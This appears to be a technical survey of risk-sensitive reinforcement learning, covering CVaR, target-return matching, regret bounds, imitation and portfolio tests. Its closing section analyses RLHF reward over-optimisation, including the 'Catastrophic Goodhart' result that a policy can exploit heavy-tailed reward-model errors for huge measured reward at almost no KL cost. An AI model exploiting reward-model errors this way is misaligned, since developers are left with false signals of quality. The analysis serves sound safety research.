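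### One method for targets and tails

Ávila Pires and colleagues returned to tracking the reward and studied the limits of this approach. They call the running total "stock", and the designer picks its starting value. At each step, the agent adds the new reward to the stock and divides the sum by the discount factor. This division keeps past and future rewards in the same units. The agent stores a return distribution for each combination of state and stock, and optimises a score of the stock plus the future return.

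Two conditions replace those of Marthe and colleagues. The first is a weak form of independence, which requires that if one policy scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does so when the starting point is random. The second is that multiplying all returns by the discount factor must not reverse a preference. Translation is no longer required, because the stock supplies the missing information. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the two conditions suffice for problems with a fixed number of steps, and that if either fails, a single greedy step can go wrong in some MDP.

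For infinite-horizon discounted problems, the proofs also need the score to change by no more than a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance. It is an open question whether this exact condition is necessary, but some condition like it probably is. Suppose an agent's only objective is to maximize the probability of a return above zero, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. If it plans to take the reward at the next step, waiting now doesn't lower that probability, because a discounted reward is still above zero. The same is true at every later step, so the planner can keep choosing to wait, and the agent then never collects the reward.

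The same algorithm can aim for a target return or guard against the tail, depending on the utility of the final stock. If the utility is −|x| and the starting stock is minus the target, the agent tries to finish as close as possible to the target return, so overshooting is penalised too. If the utility is min(x, 0) and the starting stock is minus the threshold, the agent minimises the shortfall below the threshold, which is Bäuerle and Ott's subproblem for CVaR.

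Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent along these lines and tested it on small grids. In one grid, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1. After a single training run, the agent could produce different returns. Across 30 runs, it averaged 6.95 for a target of 7, 3.00 for a target of 3 and −7.87 for a target of −8. In another grid, with a discount factor of one half, the agent hit targets of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 by waiting until discounting had reduced the reward to the target.

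For CVaR, the grid had a safe exit worth 1 and another worth 3, which the agent could reach only through a square that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent went to the safe exit when α was small and more often to the other as α rose. The risk was small, since even with bad luck the shortest route to the risky exit returns 0.988 after discounting, compared with 0.994 for the safe exit. Some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is wrong at any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace these failures to estimation errors. A badly chosen threshold can make all actions look equally good, so the agent moves at random, and the division by the discount factor then pushes the threshold further and further out of reach.

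The largest test was the video game Pong, where a point won counts 1 and a point lost counts −1. The agent had to finish with a requested score rather than win by as much as possible.

| Requested return | Average return | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

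The agent did well except at 4, where Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect the training data contained too few useful examples. They also had to cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts for only 0.32 and one scored after a minute for 0.07, so the agent soon loses the ability to correct its total.

### A target value is not a target distribution

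None of this matches a target distribution, which would require a particular spread of returns. An agent that aims for a return of 3 is penalized for any spread around 3.

The difference decides whether the method applies. Suppose the target is a return of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the score is minus the Wasserstein distance from it. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 both score −0.5, so under the weak independence condition, swapping one for the other in some of the branches should not change the score. But an even mixture of the two scores 0, which is perfect, so the condition fails. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that it fails for every Wasserstein target unless the target is a single value. With discounting, that value must also be zero, which is why they move the target into the starting stock.

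CVaR fails the condition too, as the coin showed, but the fix for CVaR does not carry over to a KL penalty. It works for CVaR because the formula maximises over the threshold. The planner and the threshold are then both chosen to maximise the same objective, so the program can fix either one first. A KL penalty also has a dual form, but there an opponent picks the rewards to minimise the agent's score. When the museum robot matches its target perfectly, the opponent's best reply is to reward both wings equally. Every policy then ties, so a backward pass with those rewards cannot determine which one the robot should use.

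Matching a distribution over outcomes or returns is still possible. The divergence is convex in the agent's distribution, so a planner can solve a series of ordinary problems, adjust the rewards after each one to correct for what is over- or under-represented, and mix the resulting policies. This takes many backward passes instead of one, and the agent has to pick a policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. A designer who can specify the target as a distribution over paths avoids both the extra passes and the random mixture.

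### A planner with a certificate

In July 2026 Mirzanejad and colleagues published a planner meant to work without the extra state. It handles CVaR and rank-dependent scores, such as the one with squared ranks. The planner sorts the returns from each state into K equal slices, from best to worst, and keeps only the average of each slice. It works backwards on these averages to get a candidate policy. It then calculates the candidate's return distribution in the original problem, tests changes to single actions, and accepts a change only if the score at the start improves. It repeats this with more slices and reports the gap between the best score found and an upper bound.

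They compared it with the published results of Ávila Pires and colleagues on four 5 × 5 grids. The goal was worth 50, and the median differences were:

| α | Difference in CVaR | Reported gap | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.58 | 0.085 | 724 s |
| 0.05 | −4.42 | 0.020 | 1,220 s |
| 0.10 | +7.16 | 0 | 212 s |
| 0.25 | +5.02 | 0.005 | 7.5 s |
| 0.50 | +9.42 | 0.003 | 1.4 s |
| 1.00 | +9.73 | 0.004 | 1.7 s |

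The planner outperformed the learned agent for α of 0.1 and above, but it knew the transition probabilities, while the learned agent had to learn from experience. The results for α = 1 give an idea of how much this knowledge helped. The objective there is just the mean, which textbook methods optimize exactly when the model is known, and the planner's lead was largest. The learned agent did better in the extreme tails, where a risk-averse designer would most want help.

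The certificate can be wrong. In the betting game the player starts with 5 units and bets up to 5 in each of ten rounds, and the cost is 100 minus the final wealth. A bet wins its own amount with probability 0.7 and ten times that with probability 0.05, and otherwise loses. At α = 0.2 the planner returns a policy that never bets, with a cost of exactly 95, and certifies it as optimal to within a gap of about 10⁻¹⁴. Rigter and colleagues report a lower tail cost, 91.79. The two papers may have used slightly different games, since their lowest mean costs also differ, but a hand calculation with the rules above shows that never betting is not optimal. A player who bets 1 in every round ends with an average of about 6.7 units in the worst fifth of games, a cost of 93.3.

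The backward pass has the fault that Marthe and colleagues identified. It ranks the actions in every state by the risk measure meant for the start. In the first coin example, it would discard the gamble after tails and give an upper bound of about 4, although 5 is attainable. Mirzanejad and colleagues do say that the certificate is formal only for the simplified model with K slices and is a diagnostic for the original objective.

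The policies' scores are more reliable because the planner calculates each policy's return distribution in the original problem, with a known limit on the rounding error. In a ten-period inventory problem at α = 0.02, it found a policy with a tail cost of 373.26, about 3.4 percent below the best earlier result of 386.49. That improvement holds even if the reported gap of 85.52 is unreliable.

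## Learning from samples

Mirzanejad and colleagues' planner knew the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to learn from experience, and the objective affects how much experience it needs. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 episodes. Its estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of the worst 50 returns, and at α = 0.01 it is the average of the worst ten. An average of 50 numbers is about 4.5 times as noisy as an average of 1,000 equally variable ones.

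The other 950 episodes still help to locate the threshold, and an agent that builds a model of its environment can learn from every transition in them. But *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that no algorithm can avoid needing more episodes when α is small. The proof uses pairs of policies that look almost the same but have very different CVaRs. For example, one policy might return 1 in 95 percent of episodes and another in 96 percent, with both returning 0 otherwise. At α = 0.05, their CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. In 1,000 episodes of each, the first policy returns 0 an average of 50 times and the second 40 times, but chance typically shifts that difference by about 9. An agent that maximizes the mean could distinguish means of 0.5 and 0.7 with the same confidence after about 13 episodes of each policy.

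A divergence penalty can take fewer samples to learn, but part of this advantage comes from a weakness. Rare disasters barely affect the penalty, so the agent needs little data about them. If no disaster has occurred in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence limit. If the target distribution gives disasters a probability of one in a million, even that rate would add only 0.024 to the KL divergence.

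A better reason applies when the target covers whole paths and includes the environment's own probabilities. Those probabilities cancel in the log-ratio, so the agent can calculate it exactly for each action from its own policy and the target's, and has only averages left to learn.

### Regret bounds for CVaR

Theorists use regret to measure the performance an agent loses while learning. For CVaR, regret is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent used, summed over K episodes. If regret grows like √K, the average gap per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

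Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bound for CVaR. Their algorithm estimates the MDP from past episodes. Where data are scarce, it moves some probability to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to go and look. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the regret is at most of order

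H^(3/2) × S^(3/2) × √(AK) / α,

leaving out logarithms. The bound also covers other weightings of the return distribution. The factor 1/α is then replaced by the largest weight that the objective gives to any part of the distribution. This is 1 for the mean, 2 for the score with squared ranks, 5.5 for an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.1, and 20 for CVaR at α = 0.05. By this measure, a softer form of caution is much cheaper to learn.

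Wang, Kallus and Sun improved the bound with an algorithm called CVaR-UCBVI. Like Bäuerle and Ott's method, it works backwards, but it uses estimated shortfalls. It subtracts a bonus from each estimate, and the bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so actions the agent has rarely tried look better than they otherwise would. The table compares the bounds for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the number of episodes needed for a given average regret at α = 0.05, divided by the number needed at α = 1.

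| Result | Order of regret | Episodes at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK) / α | × 400 |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun, any returns | √(SAK) / α | × 400 |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun, continuous returns | √(SAK / α) | × 20 |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | √(SAK / α) | × 20 |

The factor of 20 matches the simple count of one tail episode in every 20. However, the proof of the sharper bound assumed that every return distribution has a density above some minimum, so it does not cover the delivery robot or any other problem with only a few possible returns.

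Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes this condition without changing the algorithm. The threshold formula for CVaR gives zero at a threshold of zero, because returns are never negative. The threshold b that the algorithm picks must give at least as high a value, so its estimated average shortfall is at most αb, and therefore at most α. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no larger than its mean, and is therefore at most α plus an estimation error that shrinks with learning. Its standard deviation is then at most about √α, and dividing by α gives the 1/√α in the bound.

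Chen's full bound contains two further terms, of order SAHK^(1/4)/α and S²AH/α, which matter less as K grows. For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, Chen's condition for the main term to dominate requires about ten billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions and has to learn only the transitions. The bounds show how difficulty grows as α falls, but they are a poor guide to how many episodes a real project needs.

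### Entropic risk and long episodes

For entropic risk, the length of the episode matters more. Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, give two algorithms whose regret is at most of order

[ (e^(θH) − 1) / θ ] × H × √(S²AK),

where θ is the strength of the risk aversion and each step's reward again lies between 0 and 1. As θ approaches zero, the factor in brackets approaches H. For 10 steps it is 17 at θ = 0.1 and about 22,000 at θ = 1. For 20 steps at θ = 1 it is 485 million.

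The exponential comes from rare events. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 22,000 chance of earning nothing in an episode and otherwise earns 10. At θ = 1, the chance of earning nothing lowers its entropic risk from 10 to 9.31, yet the agent may run 22,000 episodes without seeing it happen. CVaR at α = 0.05 falls by only 0.009, because no outcome can count for more than 20 times its probability.

Liang and Luo also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable, with a lower limit of order [(e^(θH/6) − 1)/θ] × √(SAHK). Their proof covers only risk-seeking agents, for which θ is the strength of the preference for risk, but the rare event suggests that cautious agents have the same difficulty. A designer can largely limit the growth by choosing a smaller θ for longer tasks. At θ = 1/H, the factor in brackets is 1.7 times its risk-neutral value.

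### A greedy rule that optimises neither kind of CVaR

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of future returns for each action in each state. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, show that choosing the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR, an intuitive way to make an agent cautious, can lead to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

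Suppose an agent can either collect 3.5 and stop or play a game. The game pays 20 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a "narrow" gamble that pays 3 or 5 with equal probability and a "wide" gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Play; narrow gamble on tails | 4 | 3 |
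| Play; wide gamble on tails | 5 | 0 |

After tails, the greedy agent compares the worst halves of the two gambles, 3 and 0, and chooses the narrow one. At the start, it evaluates the full distribution that results from this choice, which is 20 half the time and 3 or 5 otherwise. This has a CVaR of 4, so the agent plays. It follows the middle plan, while static CVaR favours the wide gamble and nested CVaR favours stopping. The greedy rule applies static CVaR to the future separately in each state, and its choices in different states don't all optimize the same objective.

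Lim and Malik fix the problem with a new update rule whose threshold moves as rewards arrive, much as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. With a starting threshold of 10, the agent takes the wide gamble, as static CVaR requires. The rule is a small addition to existing algorithms, and Lim and Malik report better CVaR policies on synthetic and real data.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) raises two objections to Lim and Malik's repair. The first is that they prove the best policy is a fixed point of their update, but not that learning converges to it. The second is that the agent takes its threshold from the return distribution it has learned so far. In the game above, an agent that currently uses the narrow gamble has a median return of 5. With 5 as its threshold, the narrow gamble has an average shortfall of 1 and the wide one 2.5, so the agent never switches.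 The paper's own method, TQL, has a convergence proof, works for other risk measures too, and did better than Lim and Malik's method in the paper's experiments. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) adds that Lim and Malik concentrate on problems where some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for CVaR.

### Blindness to success

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, making actions more likely if they led to good returns. The standard version for CVaR runs a batch of N episodes, keeps the worst αN, and weights each by how far its return lies below the α-quantile. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this method can stop an agent from learning at all.

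One example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20 percent of episodes and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. In the worst 5 percent of trips through the zone, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so a longer route around the zone has a much better CVaR.

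The standard method never learned the longer route. At one stage of training, 90 percent of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and these all had the same low return. The worst 5 percent of episodes therefore all had returns equal to the quantile. This gave them zero weight, so the updates left the policy unchanged. If the agent took the longer route by chance and reached the target, the method discarded that episode because its return was high. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

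They also bound the chance of escape. If a quarter of returns are tied at the bottom, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes, the method has less than one chance in ten million of escaping within a million training steps. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the quantile estimated from each batch is then usually closer to the true value.

Their fix, CeSoR, starts training with α = 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and gradually lowers α to the intended level. It also learns which conditions are dangerous and trains on them more often than they naturally occur, for example by placing a guard in more of the episodes, then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling the tail directly would cut the variance of the gradient to at most α times its former value, which makes up for using so few episodes.

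CeSoR learned faster than the standard method and achieved a higher mean and CVaR in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task. In the maze, it took the long route. In the driving task, it kept a safe distance from the car in front, while a risk-neutral agent crashed and the standard CVaR agent stayed needlessly far back.

The method requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but mostly impossible with patients. Because training starts at α = 1, the agent's early policies ignore risk. This is harmless in simulation, but a designer who needs safety during training would have to find another way to show the agent successful episodes.

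### Copying an expert's attitude to risk

Demonstrations are one such way, and they also spare the designer from choosing α or a utility function, because an expert's returns already reflect an attitude to risk. Earlier methods matched the mean of the expert's returns and their CVaR at one level. Lazzati and Metelli match the whole return distribution in Wasserstein distance. Their work is the most direct use of a target distribution to convey an attitude to risk.

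The paper first shows that the learner needs memory. Suppose the expert is the variance-averse agent from earlier, which gets 0 or 1 at random and then chooses the other, so its total is always 1. A learner whose policy depends only on the current state and step can't tell which reward it got first. If it chooses 0 with probability q, its return is 0 with probability q/2, 2 with probability (1 − q)/2 and 1 otherwise. The distance between its return distribution and the expert's is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q.

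Remembering the total reward so far is enough. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the learner copies how often the expert takes each action for each combination of step, state and running total, it reproduces the expert's return distribution exactly. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they round rewards to a grid, which adds an error of at most H times the grid spacing. Both of their algorithms assume that the learner knows the expert's reward function:

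- RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning) doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It counts the expert's actions for each combination and copies their frequencies. To reach a Wasserstein distance of ε, it needs at most on the order of SAH⁶/ε³ demonstrations.
- RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions) estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations, then solves a linear program for the policy that comes closest to it. It needs on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations, however many states and actions there are.

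RS-KT needs so few samples because a return distribution is simpler than a policy. The expert only has to show what returns it gets, and the learner uses the known transitions to work out how to get them.

The main experiment's results are averages over 50 random problems, each with 2 states, 2 actions and 5 steps. The experts' behaviour depended on the past. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the learner's returns and the expert's. The last two columns show results for ordinary imitation methods without memory.

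| Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | Behaviour cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The ordinary methods stopped improving at a distance of about 0.07, as expected of learners without memory. When the expert had no memory either, ordinary behaviour cloning was slightly better than both new methods. With a coarse grid spacing of 0.5, RS-KT's distance was still 0.106 after 10,000 demonstrations, worse than the ordinary methods.

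Lazzati and Metelli also wanted to test whether RS-KT needs fewer demonstrations than RS-BC in large problems. With 300 states, RS-BC's error was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. RS-KT's linear program was too slow to run, so they measured only the error of its estimate of the expert's return distribution. This was 0.008, so a policy from an exact solution would be within about 0.016 of the expert, apart from rounding. RS-KT therefore needs fewer demonstrations in this problem, provided its linear program can be solved.

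Here too, a small α increases the amount of data needed. To guarantee CVaR at α = 0.05 as accurately as the mean, the learner must get 20 times closer to the expert overall, which by these bounds takes 400 times as many demonstrations with RS-KT and 8,000 times as many with RS-BC. The learner's actual CVaR may well be closer to the expert's than the bounds guarantee. If the reward is unknown, a polynomial number of demonstrations is still enough in theory to match returns under every possible reward, but nobody has a practical algorithm for this. The learner will also copy the expert's risk-taking, even if the expert is reckless.

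### Two new ways to learn CVaR

Tracking the reward so far solves the planning problem for static CVaR, but it makes learning slow because the agent in Bäuerle and Ott's construction gets no feedback until the episode ends. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out a second problem, which arises in discounted tasks that never end. No step gives a reward, so each update only multiplies an average of old values by the discount factor γ. A table of values that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and any other bounded table shrinks towards zero.

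They solve this by rewarding the agent at each step for how much it reduces the shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent earns 4, 3 and 5. The shortfall falls from 10 to 6, then to 3, then to 0, so the new rewards are 4, 3 and 3. The new rewards always add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one. The starting shortfall depends only on the threshold, so the best policy does not change. With discounting, the method also rescales the remaining shortfall at every step. Muni and colleagues prove that the new update converges to the correct values from any bounded starting table.

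A learning agent can also use each step to calculate what the same reward would have done to every other possible gap. The paper's version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, therefore updates all the gaps on a grid at once, so a single training run works for every α. For a grid spacing of Δ, the CVaR of the planned policy is at most γΔ / ((1 − γ)α) below the best possible. At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05 this bound is 380Δ, so a small α requires a fine grid.

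In the test, a robot crossed a small map with noisy steering, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and eventually switched to a longer, safer route. For small α, it had a higher CVaR than a risk-neutral robot. Q-learning closely matched the planner that knew the transition probabilities, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. The main experiments include no agent trained on the old end-of-episode reward, so they don't measure how much faster the new rewards make learning.

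Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, instead optimise the CVaR of the reward in a single period, such as one day's result in a factory, once the system has settled into steady operation. With α = 0.05, this is the average result over the worst 5 percent of days. It is the same whether those days are scattered through the year or consecutive, although a long run of bad days might bankrupt the owner. Static CVaR of the return would differ between the two cases.

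This version is easier to learn in one respect. The threshold applies to each day's reward separately, so the agent doesn't need to track a running total, and every day provides a new observation, where static CVaR needs a whole episode. The difficulty is that the threshold depends on the policy, which keeps changing. The algorithm updates three estimates from a single stream of experience, here restated for rewards:

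1. It raises the threshold by a small amount proportional to α if the day's reward is above it, and lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − α otherwise. These movements balance when a fraction α of days fall at or below the threshold.
2. It updates the value of the action just taken, using the threshold minus the day's shortfall divided by α as the reward.
3. It moves the policy slightly towards the actions that currently look best.

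The policy changes more slowly than the threshold, so the threshold has time to catch up. Wang, Cao and colleagues prove that the threshold and the action values follow the changing policy. Their proof that the policy converges to a locally optimal one requires it to get close enough to such a policy late enough in training. In simulations of machine replacement and energy storage, the method came closer on average to the best CVaR than RED, an existing algorithm, and changed its preferred actions less often.

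### Portfolios

Investment is a natural setting for comparing the two objectives, because investors are familiar with both targets and CVaR. Two studies from 2026 nearly make this comparison.

Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the expected utility of final wealth minus a penalty in each period for the CVaR of that period's losses. This objective differs from both static and nested CVaR. The penalty depends only on the current situation and the chosen portfolio, and future outcomes are averaged in the ordinary way, so the agent can still plan backwards. To get enough bad periods to learn from, they fit a statistical model of how the assets move together and train partly on simulated markets.

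On seven assets, including US and Chinese shares and gold, the portfolio managed by the chosen combination of ten trained policies grew by 34.13 percent a year. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation, was 2.31. Both figures were higher than those of all six benchmarks. Mixing simulated and historical data reduced monthly trading by 41.5 percent compared with using historical data alone, while growth was similar. But the test lasted only 22 months. Even if monthly returns were independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio would be about 0.8. The worst 5 percent of 22 months is about one month, so the test gives little evidence of whether the CVaR charge protected the investor.

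Halperin and Itkin (2026), in *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, describe their method as goal-based, a term for investing towards a target wealth. However, the running cost they minimise is minus the expected gain plus a penalty on the gain's variance, and it includes no target wealth. Like target matching, a variance penalty counts unexpectedly large gains against the agent. They tested the method on 14 exchange-traded funds and report much higher Sharpe ratios than for fixed portfolios and for portfolios chosen by looking only one step ahead. They gave the agent an artificial forecasting signal whose quality they had set. The test therefore measures how well the agent turns a given forecast into trades, and provides little evidence of what it would earn without one.

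We can't rank the two objectives from these results, because the studies use different assets, information and benchmarks, and a change in any of these could outweigh the effect of the objective. The other experiments above don't compare the two objectives either, since Lazzati and Metelli compare their learners with other imitators, and the CVaR methods are tested against risk-neutral agents or each other. The guarded maze would allow a direct test, in which one agent learns to maximize CVaR at α = 0.05 and another learns to match the returns of an expert who takes the long route, with the same number of episodes for each.

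## Language-model training as a test case

Researchers use both kinds of objective to fine-tune language models, where nobody can write down the true reward. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it is a policy whose actions are tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Researchers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and training tends to push the language model toward answers that it scores too highly.

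Developers want this last stage to keep the model near behaviour they already know, to keep its answers varied, and to avoid rare harmful answers. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Suppose the original model recommends a dangerous dose in one answer in 1,000 and the fine-tuned model does so in one in 100. Ten times as many patients then get the dangerous advice, even though the KL divergence between the two models can be as low as 0.014 and the variety of answers hardly changes.

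### The target inside the KL penalty

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty for leaving the original model as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. For a given prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where y is a complete answer, r its reward, π₀ the original model and β the strength of the penalty. This is the game from earlier in which the agent chooses the probabilities, with π₀ as the default and θ = 1/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm, as before, gives

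J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*),

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

The best policy is therefore π*, which is the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised. Suppose the original model answers a complaint with a stock reply 60 percent of the time, a useful reply 30 percent and a rude one 10 percent, and the rewards are 0, 1 and −2. At β = 1, the target probabilities are 42, 57 and 1 percent. At β = 0.1, the useful reply's probability rises to 99.99 percent.

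Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) drew attention to this reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that fine-tuning approximates a posterior. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes that a policy's objective value falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times the policy's divergence from the target.

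Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be wrong even with a perfect reward, and that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF more than the reward maximisation does. Their evidence is that maximising reward alone degrades the text, while another method that matches a target without maximising any reward does about as well as RLHF. This is a good argument about fluency and variety, but it doesn't help with a flawed reward, because a target built from that reward contains the same flaws.

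The target distribution covers the model's text but not what readers do with it. For the text alone, the assumption behind KL control holds exactly, because the model sets each token's probability and no chance event intervenes. But a large divergence need not mean harm to readers. If the original model opens 1 percent of its answers with "Certainly" and the fine-tuned model opens all of them that way, the change harms nobody, yet the divergence is at least ln 100, or about 4.6, which is over 300 times the divergence of the dangerous doses.

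When an agent browses the web or runs programs, its record includes the consequences of its actions. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same derivation to whole trajectories. But if websites respond randomly, the agent can't choose the probabilities of their responses, so reweighting them in the target distribution means assuming good luck.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. They proved that if the original model's measured reward is heavy-tailed (its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential) and has a finite mean, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high mean measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

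A power law makes the result easy to derive. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds R with probability R^(−a), where a is greater than 1. Change the model so that it produces outputs with reward above R with probability R^(−1/2), keeping the original proportions within that group and among all other outputs. Those outputs alone now add at least R^(−1/2) × R = √R to the mean, which grows without limit. The divergence is at most

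R^(−1/2) ln( R^(−1/2) / R^(−a) ) = (a − 1/2) ln R / √R,

which shrinks to zero because √R grows faster than ln R. With a = 3 the figures are:

| R | Outputs moved | KL divergence | Gain in mean reward | Gain in CVaR at α = 0.1 | Largest mean gain if rewards were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 150 | 0.0002 | 0.66 standard deviations |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0.00002 | 0.26 standard deviations |
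| 10⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0.000002 | 0.09 standard deviations |

If the extreme rewards are errors, none of this gain is real. Suppose every output's true value lies between 0 and 1. Moving one output in 10,000 then changes the mean true value by at most 0.0001. A larger β doesn't help, since the gain outgrows any fixed multiple of the divergence. Because e^(r/β) grows faster than a power law shrinks, Z is infinite and the target distribution doesn't exist here.

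Real reward models have a finite number of possible inputs, so their rewards have a maximum, but the distribution below it could still resemble a heavy-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with one reward model and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with another. Both sets of rewards looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for sequences that the second model would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1 percent of answers would raise the mean reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35, so this search did not find a way to gain much reward at low divergence.

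Light-tailed error is not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value grows without limit as β falls if the true value has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose the true value is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and of 0 otherwise. The highest measured rewards then come from ordinary outputs with large errors, so the true value never gets much above 1, however strongly one selects on measured reward. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because among these outputs a higher true value still makes a high measured reward more likely.) Kwa and colleagues think this sort of dependence explains why over-optimisation occurs in practice with rewards that look light-tailed.

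### What CVaR protects and what it misses

A CVaR agent gains almost nothing from the shift in the table, because moving 1 percent of outputs to the top of the distribution barely changes the worst tenth. At R = 10,000, the shift raises the mean by 150 but raises CVaR at α = 0.1 by only 0.0002. At β = 1, the KL penalty is 0.22, about a thousand times the gain in CVaR.

Using CVaR increases the divergence needed for the exploit but does not rule it out. If the model produces only outputs with a reward above 10,000, its CVaR is also above 10,000, at a divergence of 3 ln 10,000 = 27.6 nats. With a power-law tail and a KL penalty, even an agent that maximizes CVaR would gain more from this than it loses to the penalty. A hard cap on the divergence would prevent it. At α = 0.1, a CVaR above 10,000 requires at least 90 percent of outputs to score that high, which takes a divergence of at least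 24.5 nats, whereas the mean can exceed 10,000 with a divergence of 0.005 nats.

CVaR does not guard against reward-model errors that affect typical answers. Suppose the reward model adds 1 to any answer that sounds confident. A language model that learns to sound confident all the time can gain as much in CVaR as in the mean, whether or not its answers are right. CVaR also misses a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly, because that answer is at the top of the reward distribution. Errors that make rewards too low do more damage under CVaR than under the mean. If the reward model wrongly gives −1,000 to one good answer in 1,000, the mean falls by about 1 and CVaR at α = 0.1 by about 10, so the agent has about ten times as much incentive to avoid a good answer. The agent also has to estimate CVaR from the worst few samples.

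### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Another repair keeps the mean and changes the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, whereas chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. For the first row of the table, the shift has a chi-squared divergence of about 0.01² / 10⁻¹² = 100 million, against a gain of 150. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a general limit:

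E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] ≤ (standard deviation of r under π₀) × √χ².

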